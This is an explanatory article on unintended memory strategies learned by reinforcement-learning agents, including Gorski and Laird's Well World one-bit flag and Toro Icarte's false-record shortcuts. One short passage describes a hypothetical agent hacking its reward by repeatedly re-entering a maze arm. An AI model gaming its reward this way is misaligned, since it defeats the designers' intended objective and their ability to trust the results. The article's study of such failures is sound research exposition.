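# Unintended uses of memory mechanisms learned by reinforcement-learning agents

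## What counts as an unintended use of memory?

In *Learning to use episodic memory*, Gorski and Laird (2011) gave a simulated agent a complete record of its own past. In some runs, the agent learned to ignore what it recalled and act only on whether it had recalled anything, so it used its memory as a single yes-or-no flag.

The agent in that experiment learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When such a program has a memory, it often has to learn how to use it from that reward alone. An unintended use of memory is a strategy, learned this way, that uses memory to earn reward in a way the designers did not intend. Most of the known cases come from small simulated worlds, often mazes, which makes them easy to analyse but a weak basis for predictions about larger systems.

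### Learning from reward

At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The world then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent gets more reward over time.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, write the quantity to maximise as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as 0.81. The value of an action is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

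Many algorithms work by estimating these values. In Q-learning, the method Gorski and Laird used, the agent keeps one number for every pair of situation and action, and after each step it corrects the number for the action it just took:

q(o, a) ← q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max q(o′, a′) − q(o, a) ]

Here o is the old situation, o′ the new one, r the reward just received and α a small step size. The update moves the old estimate part of the way toward a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one to keep trying alternatives. The target depends on the agent's own estimate for the new situation, which matters once the agent can alter part of that situation itself.

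### Situations that look alike

Reinforcement learning works best when the observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well. When it contains only part of that, the task is partially observable. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fundamental problem for reinforcement learning in complex settings. Different situations can then produce the same observation, and researchers call these aliased states. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling) gives the example of a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. Halfway along the track, the view is the same whether or not the cart is loaded, but the right direction depends on the load.

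The usual test case is the T-maze, which comes from experimental psychology. The agent sees a cue for left or right at the start, walks down a corridor where the cue is no longer visible, and then has to turn in the cued direction. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chains several such corridors, with a reward of +1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong one and −0.01 for every other step.

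A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. In a single T-maze, the junction looks the same after either cue. If the two cues are equally common, turning left and turning right each have a value of 0, the average of +1 and −1, so an agent with a memoryless policy can only guess. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) states the general rule that the value of an action at an observation is the average of its values in the hidden states behind that observation, weighted by how often the agent's own policy leads to each state.

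An agent that carries the cue to the junction avoids the averaging and earns about 0.9 per run over a ten-step corridor, while the guessing agent earns about −0.1. The cue is only one bit of information. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured how much information neural networks carry down such a corridor when they are trained to copy an expert's moves, not to earn reward. The networks that solved the one-bit maze carried between 1.00 and 1.50 bits, though most carried exactly one, and they dropped the information after the junction.

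Designers often give agents far more memory than a task requires, so the agents can learn to use it in ways nobody planned. Gorski and Laird, for example, note that their task required only one unit of knowledge, but the memory they supplied had unlimited capacity.

### Bit, gated, episodic and recurrent memory

Bit memory, the simplest kind, holds one or more true/false values that the agent can set or clear at any time. A bit has no built-in meaning, and its value need not reflect what has happened.

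A gated memory holds a past observation until the agent chooses to overwrite it. *Learning to use working memory* (Lloyd, Becker and colleagues, 2012) uses one to model rats in a maze. At every step, the agent either replaces the stored observation with the current one or keeps it, so whatever the memory holds is something the agent observed at some point. Toro Icarte and colleagues built a larger memory of this kind, a buffer that keeps the last few observations the agent chose to save.

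With episodic memory, storage can be automatic, so the agent controls only recall. Gorski and Laird worked in Soar, a software architecture for modelling cognition, which saves a snapshot of the agent's working memory after every processing cycle. To recall an episode, the agent supplies a cue that partially describes it. The system returns the best match, or the most recent one if several match equally well, and the agent can then step forward to the next episode. *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory* (2020) points out that researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, tend to use "episodic memory" for a stored trace of the network's internal activity. The psychologist Endel Tulving used it for a kind of mental time travel, in which a person re-enters an experience and moves about in it. Soar's memory is closer to Tulving's idea, at least in that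 the agent can move forward through past episodes.

In recurrent memory, a neural network passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, computing the new list from the old one, the latest observation and the latest action. The best-known design is the LSTM (long short-term memory). A standard recurrent network has no separate commands for storing or recalling, so nobody can read its strategy from a list of memory actions. What it keeps depends on its connection weights, which training adjusts along with everything else.

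### Memory as something to learn

An agent with a memory needs a rule for using it. Designers can write that rule by hand, as in earlier Soar agents, or the agent can learn it by treating the memory as part of its world. The agent's input then becomes a pair, (observation, memory content), and its choice becomes a pair, (outward action, memory action), where a memory action is an internal step such as write, hold or retrieve. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any standard algorithm for learning memoryless policies can run on this enlarged problem, because the agent's present input now includes information about the past.

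In a T-maze, an agent with one bit of memory could use it to store the cue. After a left cue, the agent steps forward and writes 1. It keeps the 1 down the corridor, so its input at the end is (junction, 1). After a right cue, it writes 0 and arrives at (junction, 0). These inputs have separate entries in its table of values, so it can learn to turn left at the first and right at the second.

Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to let an agent change its memory. The agent can choose memory actions from the same list as its ordinary actions, in which case each change to memory takes a step. Or it can act and write to memory in the same step, which saves time but doubles the number of choices for every bit of memory. With three outward actions and four bits, the agent has 48 combinations to choose from at each step.

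In either design, the reward still depends on the outward result. Gorski and Laird gave their agents no reward for using memory. They subtracted 0.1 for an internal action and 1 for an outward one, but the penalty was the same whatever the agent recalled. Unintended uses can arise because different ways of using memory can get the same reward. A T-maze agent that writes 1 for "left" gets the same reward as one that writes 1 for "right". So does an agent with a much stranger scheme, provided the scheme brings it to the correct turn in the same number of steps.

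### Whose intention?

The intention that matters here is the designers'. An agent needs no plan of its own for its use of memory to be unintended. (Martin and colleagues use "unintentionally" a little differently, for agents that came to rely on visible paths in their surroundings simply because the paths were there to see.)

Sometimes the designers wrote down the intended strategy. For each of their tasks, Gorski and Laird described which retrievals an optimal agent would make and what it would do next. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) specifies less. For each of its 32 robot tasks, it lists the information the agent must memorise, such as the number of the cup that hides a ball, but not how the agent should remember it.

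The intended use of memory is often only implicit in the task. *ALER* (2026) describes a T-maze that hides the agent's position along the corridor, so that the agent itself has to carry the cue to the junction. Readers can reasonably infer that the designers wanted the agent to keep the cue in its memory, but this inference is weaker evidence of intent than a strategy the designers wrote down. Where researchers only wanted to see what an agent would learn, "unintended" means little more than "different from the obvious solution".

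Building a task around one memory strategy does not guarantee that a learner will use it. Zilli and Hasselmo (2008), in *The Influence of Markov Decision Process Structure on the Possible Strategic Use*, note that more than one memory mechanism can often solve the same task. *Analyses of Markov decision process structure regarding the possible strategic use* adds that people and animals in experiments may not be using the memory strategy the experimenter wants. Gorski, in *Learning to Use Memory*, reports that small changes to a task dramatically affected how well agents learned to use memory, and that it was hard to construct a task that drew out the desired use.

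### Failure and reward hacking

An agent may fail to learn any good use for its memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that around half of their LSTM runs ended in poor policies on two grid-world tasks designed to test memory. That is a failure to learn, and it needs a different explanation from a strategy that works. A strategy works if the agent earns its reward dependably, even if it earns less than the maximum. With the one-bit strategy, Gorski and Laird's agent took an extra outward action each time it became thirsty, but it still found water.

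Switching off an agent's memory, called a lesion, helps show whether the agent relies on it. If reward collapses, the agent was relying on its memory, though perhaps not as intended. If reward stays high, the information the agent needed must have been somewhere else.

Unintended use of memory differs from reward hacking, in which an agent gets reward in a way the designers did not want. Suppose a T-maze gives +1 for every entry into the correct arm and, through an oversight, does not end the run there. An agent that repeatedly stepped in and out of the arm would be hacking the reward. The thirsty agent, by contrast, went to a well and drank, which is what its designers meant to reward. Only the internal mechanism that led it there was unexpected.

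A more similar case is an agent that learns the wrong criterion. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in T-mazes where the type of floor always matched the side of the reward. The agent found the reward in about 99% of runs. When they randomized the side of the reward independently of the floor, it found the reward only about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor. This case did not involve memory, but it has the same structure. Two strategies earn equal reward in training but lead to different actions when conditions change, so it matters in practice which one the agent has learned.

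### Four departures from the intended use

- The act of recalling serves as the signal, as in Gorski and Laird's one-bit case.
- Missing content serves as the signal: some of the agents that Lloyd and colleagues simulated stored only one of two cues and treated its absence as the other.
- The record is false, because the agent writes down something that has not happened.
- The information stays outside the memory: Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, describes agents that could look back at a cue but came to steer by the path they had taken, and even an agent with no internal memory can solve some memory tasks this way.

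A false record may not belong on this list, because under the strict definition it counts as an unintended use only if it earns the agent more reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a small world containing a cookie, a button and an invisible force that drags the agent downward until it presses the button. One bit is enough to record whether the force is on. But the agent can write "off" before it has pressed the button, and its next input then looks like one from which the cookie is easy to reach. The learning rule therefore assigns a high value to writing "off" early, even though the force is still on. The agent's estimate of future reward rises, but the reward it receives may not. Toro Icarte and colleagues offer this as one reason why learning with bit memory is unstable, not as a strategy that agents settled on.

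## How did an agent come to use episodic memory as a single bit?

Gorski and Laird came across the one-bit strategy while testing whether an agent could learn, from reward alone, when to search its record of the past, what to search for and what to do with the result. The agents learned the intended use in two of the three experiments with episodic memory, but in the other, more than a quarter of them learned a different one.

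### Well World

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) divides Soar's long-term knowledge into three stores: procedural memory for skills, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for experiences. Procedural memory consists of rules that respond to whatever is in working memory, the agent's short-term store. The rules that Gorski and Laird wrote for their agent only proposed actions. In any situation the agent could move to a neighbouring place, consume what it found there or search its memory, and it had to learn which to do. At first it did not know that an "empty" well has nothing to drink, or that water ends thirst.

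The agent's world, Well World, has two wells with a shelter between them. The agent sees only its current location. Only one well has water at a time, and when the agent drinks from it, that well empties and the other fills. From the shelter, the agent cannot see which well is full, but it could work this out from a record of where it last drank.

Thirst goes back to 0 after a drink and rises by 0.1 per time step. Once it passes 1.0, the agent counts as thirsty until it drinks again. The rewards are as follows.

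| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Outward action (moving or consuming) | −1 |
| Internal action (using memory) | −0.1 |
| Each time step spent thirsty | −2 |
| Consuming safety at the shelter when not thirsty | +2 |
| Drinking when thirsty | +8 |

Rewards that fall on the same step add up, so a thirsty agent that moves receives a reward of −3. Gorski and Laird chose these values so that the agent would do best by staying at the shelter until it was thirsty, going straight to the full well, drinking and coming back. They gave internal actions a smaller penalty than outward ones because internal actions take roughly a tenth of the time. In a 2009 conference version of the paper, they add that the smaller penalty sped up learning but did not change what the agents eventually learned.

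At the start of each trial, the agent picked its actions at random half of the time, and this share then fell steadily to zero. Each trial ran continuously, without resetting the agent. The published learning curves are averages over 250 trials, smoothed and rescaled so that optimal behaviour appears as a reward of 0 per action.

### When the agents learned the intended use

In the first experiment, the agent had to learn which cue to use to search its memory. When thirsty, it was supposed to search for "resource: water". Both wells carried that label, whether full or empty, so the search returned the last well the agent had visited, and the agent was then supposed to go to the other one. Because it learned a separate value for each situation, it could not learn this as a general rule. It had to learn to choose Well 2 after recalling Well 1, and then learn the reverse.

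The agent quickly learned to behave optimally when "resource: water" was the only cue. Adding five useless cues, which retrieved either nothing or a scene at the shelter, slowed learning but did not prevent it. Agents with a lesioned memory earned little reward because they could not tell from what they saw where the water was.

The third experiment required a cue with two features. Gorski and Laird added a third well that never had water, and coloured it red and the other places blue. The agent always passed the red well on its way to the shelter, so a search for "resource: water" retrieved the red well, and a search for "color: blue" retrieved the shelter. Only a cue with both features would retrieve the last blue well it had visited. The agent could build this cue through successive retrievals, each adding one feature. It learned to do this when those were the only two features available,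 and it learned more slowly when it could also choose "resource: shelter" and "color: red".

Gorski calls this use virtual sensing, because the agent recalls a part of the world that it cannot currently see. The recalled information is reliable even when the agent behaves erratically. In the world with two wells, the last well the agent visited is nearly always empty, because the agent either drank there or found it dry. The exception is when the agent visits a full well and leaves without drinking. After a wrong turn, the agent can search its memory again and get the right answer. Gorski and Laird found that random actions in this task did not prevent agents from recovering.

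### Recalling the last move

The second experiment was about the order of events. The agent no longer chose a cue, because every search used its whole current situation. It had two memory actions. "Retrieve" ran the search, and "advance" moved on to the next episode. The intended strategy for a thirsty agent at the shelter was:

1. Retrieve the last time it was thirsty at the shelter.
2. Advance, to see where it went next.
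3. Go to the other well.
4. Drink.

Suppose the agent last drank at Well 1. Advancing shows it at Well 1, so it goes to Well 2, which filled up when Well 1 became empty. The next time it is thirsty, advancing shows it at Well 2, so it goes to Well 1.

The strategy works only if the agent behaved sensibly the last time it was thirsty. If it consumed safety instead of leaving for a well, the recalled episode contains nothing about wells. Gorski and Laird also explain that the agent recalls its first response to thirst, which may not be the action that quenched it. If it went to an empty well before finding water at the other, it recalls the empty well and then goes to the opposite one, where it has just drunk the water.

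Agents took much longer to learn this task, and their performance levelled off after about 4,500 actions. Performance jumped at action 4,000, when the agents stopped taking random actions. Random actions were already very rare by then, so even a few must have been lowering performance a lot. Gorski and Laird attribute this to the intended strategy's need for a precise sequence of actions.

After the jump, average reward settled just below the optimum. Gorski and Laird found that 71% of the 250 trials had reached optimal behaviour. According to the conference version, the agents in all the other trials, roughly 70, had settled on the same alternative behaviour.

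### The one-bit strategy

An agent that uses the alternative does not search its memory when it becomes thirsty. It goes straight to one of the wells, and it picks the same well every time. Suppose this is Well 1. If Well 1 has water, the agent drinks. If Well 1 is empty, the agent does the following:

1. It retrieves an episode while it is still at the empty well.
2. It goes back to the shelter.
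3. It goes to Well 2, because a retrieval has happened.
4. It drinks.

The retrieval lets the agent distinguish aliased states. A thirsty agent at the shelter sees the same things whether it has yet to try Well 1 or has just found it empty, but it should go to Well 1 in the first case and Well 2 in the second. Without a memory, an agent that always picked Well 1 would keep walking back and forth between that well and the shelter. A retrieval leaves something in working memory that differentiates the two situations, so the agent can learn a different move for each.

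Gorski and Laird do not describe a test showing that the agent ignored the content of the retrieved episode. This would be hard to confirm by watching the agent, because it always retrieves at the same empty well and uses its current situation as the cue. It therefore probably recalls much the same episode each time, an earlier visit to that well when it was dry. A test would have to change the recalled episode and check whether the agent still went to Well 2.

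In *Exploring the Space of Computational Memory Models*, Derbinsky and Gorski (2010) call episodic memory used this way a "stigmergic memory". In biology, stigmergy is the way insects such as ants and termites coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. Here the agent leaves a trace for itself in its own working memory.

Gorski and Laird compare the strategy to two earlier systems. One is a set of agents that Michael Littman built in 1994, which learned to switch memory bits on and off. The other is the agent in *Storm* (Pearson, Gorski and colleagues, 2007), which moved around a five-by-five grid with three boxes. One box was worth +10, another was worth −10, and the third held a symbol that indicated which was the good one. The agent learned to open the third box, retrieve the symbol from long-term memory and go to the right place. Littman's bits are the closer comparison,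 because the *Storm* agent had to use the symbol's content, even though it carried only one bit of information, while in Well World the content made no difference.

### What the strategy costs

The two strategies are easiest to compare over two consecutive thirsts, because the water is in Well 1 during one thirst and in Well 2 during the other.

| | Intended strategy | One-bit strategy |
|---|---|---|
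| Water in Well 1 | retrieve, advance, go to Well 1, drink | go to Well 1, drink |
| Water in Well 2 | retrieve, advance, go to Well 2, drink | go to Well 1, retrieve, go to shelter, go to Well 2, drink |
| Total moves to reach water | 2 | 4 |
| Total memory actions | 4 | 1 |

The one-bit strategy takes two extra moves every second time the agent gets thirsty, or an average of one extra move per thirst. This matches the one extra action that Gorski and Laird report, if their figure is an average.

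Each extra move carries a penalty of 3, so the agent loses 6 over the two thirsts. It also takes three fewer memory actions, which saves 0.3. The net loss is 5.7, or 2.85 per thirst.

This calculation assumes that the thirst penalty does not apply to memory actions. The published rules charge 2 for every time step the agent is thirsty, but they do not make clear whether a memory action takes up a time step. If it does, each memory action costs a thirsty agent 2.1. The intended strategy then spends 8.4 on memory over two thirsts. The one-bit strategy spends 2.1 on memory and 6 on extra moves, a total of 8.1, which makes it slightly better than the intended one. Since Gorski and Laird call it suboptimal, they probably did not charge the full thirst penalty for memory actions. (The ranking would also hold if the agent needed another memory action to clear its flag.)

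The one-bit strategy takes some extra moves, but it wastes only half as many as an agent with no memory would. Such an agent, picking a well at random each time it leaves the shelter, is wrong half of the time. It therefore makes one failed trip per drink on average, and each failed trip takes two moves.

The remaining waste comes from what the one-bit strategy records, not from the small size of the memory. Its flag records that the agent has just tried its usual well and found it empty, and by then the agent has already made the wasted trip. One bit is enough for optimal behaviour if it records which well the agent last drank from. Gorski and Laird confirmed this in a fourth experiment, using an agent with an explicit bit and fixed rules for setting it.

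The loss is hard to see in an average over many trials. If an agent has ten steps without thirst after each drink, the intended strategy earns about 0.7 per action under the published rewards, and the one-bit strategy earns about 0.5. With 29% of agents using the one-bit strategy, the average over all trials is about 0.05 below the optimum. A reader who saw only the learning curve could easily conclude that every agent had learned the intended strategy slightly imperfectly.

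### Why the agents got stuck

Gorski and Laird attribute the result to a circular problem in learning. The agent has to learn how to use its memory while it is still learning to behave well, but its memories of past moves are useful only if it was already behaving well when it made those moves.

Early in training, half of the agent's actions are random, so its last move doesn't reliably indicate where the water is. If the agent retrieves and advances when it becomes thirsty, the two memory actions reduce its reward and it often goes to the wrong well anyway, so it lowers its estimate of the value of retrieving. Gorski and Laird note that uninformative memories bias the agent against retrieving.

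The flag does not have this problem, because it depends only on the last few steps. If the agent has just found Well 1 empty, Well 2 has water, whatever the agent did during its previous thirst. A retrieval at the empty well therefore becomes useful as soon as the agent learns to go to Well 2 afterwards. The retrieval carries a penalty of 0.1 but saves the agent from walking back to the same empty well.

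Once an agent has settled on the one-bit strategy, the intended strategy becomes less useful because the agent always goes to Well 1 first. If recall brings back the first move after the agent became thirsty, as Gorski and Laird say, then the agent would recall going to Well 1 every time, wherever the water was. Trying the intended retrieval would lower its reward without giving it any useful information. To benefit, the agent would have to vary its first move, retrieve, advance and act on the result, and do all of this over more than one bout of thirst. Random exploration is unlikely to produce that combination, and it also disrupts the sequence of moves that the strategy relies on.

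This makes the one-bit strategy a local optimum, where small changes reduce reward even though a large change would increase it. Gorski reports that the strategy was so stable that further exploration did not lead agents to the best behaviour. The conference version lists the share of trials that reached optimal behaviour when random actions faded out over different periods, both for agents that chose when to advance and for agents whose memory advanced automatically after each retrieval.

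| Random actions faded out over | Agent chose when to advance | Memory advanced automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 36% | 26% |
| 5,000 steps | 71% | 60% |
| 50,000 steps | 38% | 25% |

Ten times more exploration than in the best case cut the success rate almost in half. One plausible reason is that random actions create misleading memories, so during a long period of them the agent learns that retrieving at the shelter is not worthwhile. Gorski and Laird conclude only that exploration and learning interact in ways that need more study. The table does not show what the unsuccessful agents did in the shortest and longest conditions, so they may not all have used the one-bit strategy.

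The condition in which memory advanced automatically helps to rule out another explanation, that retrieving and then advancing is too long a sequence to learn. Gorski and Laird expected agents in this condition to do better at first because they had fewer actions to choose from. The two groups performed about equally well overall, and fewer of the agents with automatic advance reached optimal behaviour.

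The first experiment also supports the view that agents used memory as a flag because the content of their memories was unreliable during learning. Agents in that experiment, too, had to learn only one memory action, and nothing in the published design seems to have prevented them from using it as a flag. They learned the intended use instead, and the information they recalled was reliable from the start. However, the two experiments also used different cues, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reliability.

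If that is right, an agent whose memory already contained good behaviour should be less likely to get stuck. Gorski and Laird suggest guiding the agent by instruction or imitation at first, so that its episodic memory captures correct behaviour before it learns to use those memories. They did not test this.

### What the papers leave open

Neither version of the paper gives the learning rate or the discount factor, or explains exactly how a recalled episode entered the agent's table of values. The task was very small. In *Integrating Declarative Long-Term Memory Retrievals into Reinforcement Learning*, Li calls the study the closest earlier work to Li's own and says such domains have around twenty distinct symbols. The paper also has a minor inconsistency, since the table lists the 71% under 5,000 steps of exploration but the text says that random actions stopped at action 4,000.

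A more important gap concerns which episode the agent recalls. An agent that finds Well 1 empty is thirsty at the shelter twice, once before it tries the well and once after. Since Soar breaks ties by recency, it should return the second occasion, which is followed by the successful trip to Well 2. But Gorski and Laird say the agent recalls its first attempt. Some detail of the cue, such as the exact level of thirst, may have favoured the earlier episode, but they do not identify it. If the agent did recall the successful trip, its memories would remain informative even under the one-bit strategy, and it would be harder to explain why agents did not switch.

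The papers also do not explain how the flag is cleared. It has to last while the agent walks from the empty well back to the shelter, but it has to be cleared before the agent is next thirsty. Otherwise the agent would go straight to Well 2, where it has just drunk the water.

Soar's current documentation offers a partial answer. According to *Episodic Memory*, a chapter of the manual, the system ignores a memory command once it has processed it, and clears the result only when something in the command changes. *Part VIII*, a tutorial, shows an old result remaining in working memory until the system processes the next command. If the 2009 software worked the same way, a retrieved episode would still have been in working memory when the agent reached the shelter.

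Some rule would then have to change or remove the command before the agent became thirsty again. The designers probably wrote that rule, because the intended strategy needs it too. Suppose an agent recalls Well 1, goes to Well 2 and drinks. If the memory of Well 1 were still there when the agent next became thirsty, it would look newly recalled, and the agent would go back to Well 2 and find it empty. A rule that removed the command whenever the agent drank would prevent this, and would also reset the flag for any agent that used retrieval as a single bit.

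## Why could agents not learn to use a bit they were given?

Some agents in Well World had used episodic memory as a yes-or-no flag, so in a fourth experiment Gorski and Laird replaced episodic memory with a single true/false bit in working memory. The agent could set the bit through two internal actions and see its current value. The experiment used the original world with two wells.

They tested three versions of the agent:

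- In one, fixed rules wrote "true" after the agent drank at Well 1 and "false" after it drank at Well 2. The agent only had to learn how to act on the bit.
- In another, a fixed rule wrote "true" after a drink at Well 1, and the agent had to learn when to write "false".
- In the last, the agent had to learn both writes.

With both rules fixed, the agent behaved optimally within 500 actions. The other two versions did almost equally poorly, with the one-fixed-rule agent slightly ahead only between about the 250th and 1,000th actions. Gorski and Laird conclude that agents in Well World cannot learn to use bit memory.

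One proposed explanation is that a bit gives an agent far more strategies to try than episodic memory does. The agent can write to a bit at any time and for any reason, whereas searching episodic memory can only return something that happened, and the agent had few ways to search. Another proposed explanation is that mistakes are hard to undo, because an agent that writes the wrong value has no other knowledge to help it recover.

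The number of memory actions cannot fully explain the failure. An agent with a bit has only two, and agents in the first experiment learned the best behaviour with six cues to choose from. A more important difference is that mistakes last longer with a bit. A search with a useless cue wastes a step but leaves the record intact, whereas a mistaken write erases the only information the agent has.

Early in training, random actions can quickly overwrite the bit. For a rough calculation, suppose the agent has drunk, correctly recorded which well it used, and now waits at the shelter for ten steps until it is thirsty. It has five possible actions there: consume safety, go to either well, write "true" or write "false". If half of its actions are random, each step has a 10% chance of flipping the bit. After ten steps, the bit is right about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance.

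The point about recovery is only partly right. At the shelter, a thirsty agent can't tell whether its bit is correct. But if it follows the bit to an empty well, it can work out that the other well is full and correct the bit there. If the agent has learned to make this correction, the mistake wastes only one trip.

Learning to write the bit and learning to act on it also depend on each other. While the agent writes at random, the bit carries no information about the water, so acting on it brings no extra reward. But until the agent acts on the bit, it has no reason to prefer one write to the other. Fixing both rules solves this problem because the bit is then informative from the first drink. If only one rule is fixed, the problem remains, because nothing resets the bit to "false" and it stays "true" forever. This may be why the agent with one fixed rule did hardly better than the agent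 with none.

### Earlier agents with memory bits

Other researchers had already found some success with memory bits. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, the idea goes back to 1993, when Michael Littman discussed a hypothetical agent that could learn to control a memory bit. Gorski and Laird describe Littman's 1994 agents as learners, but Peshkin and colleagues write that his method started with a complete model of the task and searched through the possible policies, which is planning rather than learning by trial and error. Peshkin's coauthor Leslie Pack Kaelbling had written a paper with Littman on this kind of task, so their description probably deserves more weight.

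Peshkin and colleagues also describe a 1998 thesis by Mario Martín, whose agents did learn complex tasks, such as stacking simulated blocks, by trial and error. Martín assumed that some fixed policy would always reach the goal within a set number of steps, and did not try to find the shortest route.

Peshkin and colleagues wanted a method without these restrictions. They gave their agent one bit, with actions to set and clear it. In their cart task, the best policy is to set the bit at the unloading point and drive right while it is set, then clear it at the loading point and drive left.

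They compared two learning algorithms, SARSA(λ) and VAPS(1). In SARSA(λ), the setting λ controls how much the algorithm relies on its own estimates. At λ = 0, it updates each value using its estimate for the next step, much as Q-learning does. At λ = 1, it updates at the end of the trial, moving the value of every choice toward the reward that actually followed. VAPS(1) also learns from whole trials, but it adjusts unlikely choices more than likely ones.

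Both algorithms easily learned a cart track with three locations and a small maze in which 11 states produced only six observations. On a cart track with five locations, Peshkin and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times for 1,000 trials. Most runs reached the minimum of nine steps and stayed there, though a few reached it and later took more steps.

They then added a second loading point, where the cart picked up a load that led to a punishment. VAPS(1) still came close to the best policy, but SARSA(1) did not. Even a cart with a good policy sometimes picked up the wrong load by chance, and SARSA(1) then lowered the value of every choice in the trial equally. VAPS(1) attributed more of the punishment to the bad choice.

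Reward alone can therefore teach an agent to use one bit. Well World was harder than the cart task in some ways, since it ran continuously while the cart started afresh on every trial. Gorski and Laird also used a different learning rule, Q-learning. Peshkin and colleagues, whose paper they cite, note that Q-learning can fail to converge even on very simple tasks with hidden information, and found that λ = 1 worked best on the harder cart tasks.

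### A false record in the gravity domain

For two decades, few researchers followed up on the cart experiments. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention a 2016 attempt by Marvin Zhang and colleagues, who gave agents a memory made of decimal numbers. Zhang's group trained the agents by imitation, because reward alone did not teach them to control the memory.

Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that the main obstacle was the type of memory. They show that an agent with enough bits can always represent the best policy. It needs at most

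⌈log₂|O|⌉ + ⌈log₂|A|⌉ + ⌈log₂ u⌉ bits,

where |O| is the number of possible observations and |A| the number of actions. The last term, u, is the largest number of different beliefs about the hidden state that an ideal reasoner could hold at any one observation. With that many bits, the agent can record its last observation, its last action and its previous belief, which is everything it needs to update its belief.

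Enough bits do not help an agent that cannot learn to write to them. The small world with the cookie and the button, called the gravity domain, shows why this is hard. The agent starts in the bottom left corner with the force on. Eating the cookie earns it a reward of 1 and ends the run. While the force is on, nine out of ten attempts to move up take the agent down instead. The best policy is to press the button and then go to the cookie.

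Suppose the agent is six steps from the cookie, and the button is five steps away in the opposite direction. Going to the button and then to the cookie takes 16 steps. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Toro Icarte and colleagues used, this plan is worth 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46.

Suppose the agent writes "off" as it steps toward the cookie, without having pressed the button. Its next input is the record "off" and a location five steps from the cookie. In earlier runs, when that record was true, the agent went straight from there to the cookie. One-step learning therefore values the false write at 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, although the force is still on and the agent will probably not reach the cookie.

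The false record can also damage what the agent has already learned. When the agent fails to reach the cookie, it lowers its estimate for "off" at that location, even though the estimate was correct for runs in which it had pressed the button. In the experiments, the agent did not learn to use the bit consistently with either Q-learning or a method that looked five steps ahead.

### Non-Markovian shortcuts

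Toro Icarte and colleagues built an even simpler example, the recall task, to show how the estimate goes wrong. Every situation looks the same to the agent, and the run ends after three actions. The agent chooses a₁, a₂ or a₃ each time, and it gets a reward of 1 only if it performs all three in that order.

To keep track of where it is, the agent has a memory that starts empty and can hold one past action. At each step it decides whether to save the action it is taking. The best policy is to do a₁ and save it, then do a₂ and save it, then do a₃.

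Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has learned this policy. If its memory contains a₂, then a₃ earns 1 immediately, so choosing a₃ has a value of 1. The values of the earlier choices follow from this value.

| Memory | Choice | One-step estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | do a₃ | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ | do a₂ and save it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| empty | do a₁ and save it | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| empty | do a₂ and save it | 0.9 | 0 |

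The problem is in the last row, where the agent begins with a₂ and saves it. Its memory then contains a₂, as it does before the final step of a successful run. One-step learning discounts the value of that situation once and gives 0.9, even though the agent has skipped a₁ and can no longer get any reward. Since 0.9 is more than the 0.81 for the correct first action, the agent switches to the wrong one.

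The agent then earns nothing, and its estimate for doing a₃ after a₂ falls. It becomes less likely to choose the wrong first action and can relearn the right sequence, but the same error can then recur. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the agent's policy every 10,000 steps and found that Q-learning kept switching between the best policy and one that earned zero reward.

They call such a step a non-Markovian shortcut. A task is Markovian if the agent's current input and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows, regardless of earlier events. Q-learning relies on this property. In the recall task, different histories can lead to the same memory content, and a shortcut lets Q-learning credit one history with reward that can only follow from another.

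Bits allow more of these shortcuts than the memory for past actions does. Suppose the agent has two bits and uses 00, 01 and 10 for the three stages of the task. At the start, it can take any of the three actions and write 10, which makes its next input look like the final stage. One-step learning gives all three choices a value of 0.9, but each actually earns 0. With the memory for past actions, only one wrong first choice has this effect. Q-learning was less stable with two bits than with that memory, as Toro Icarte and colleagues expected.

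The same thing could have happened in Well World. An agent with a free bit might start to learn the one-bit strategy, writing "true" instead of retrieving when it finds Well 1 empty. If we ignore the discount and everything after the drink, a thirsty agent at the shelter then earns 4 if the bit is "true", from −3 for the move and +7 for the drink. If the bit is "false", it earns 4 when Well 1 is full and −2.1 when it is empty, an average of 0.95. One-step learning would therefore assign a value of 3.9 to writing "true" at the shelter, even though the agent has not tried any well and the write does not help it find water.

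Episodic memory may have protected agents from this. A search at the shelter probably returns a scene at the shelter, and a search at the empty well probably returns a scene at that well. If the recalled scene was part of the agent's input, the two searches had separate entries in its table of values, so the agent would not have confused searching too early with having tried Well 1. The scene's content would then have mattered because it showed where the search took place, although Gorski and Laird describe the agent as ignoring it.

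### Memories that hold only what happened

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a buffer, Ok, to prevent false records. It holds only observations the agent chose to save, up to k of them, so the agent can't store something it has not observed. When the buffer is full, saving a new observation removes the oldest. A related memory, OAk, stores each observation together with the action the agent took.

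In the gravity domain, an agent with room for one observation can save what it sees at the button, and it can only have that record if it has been there. This memory did better than both a single bit and a buffer that automatically kept the previous observation and so lost the observation from the button almost at once.

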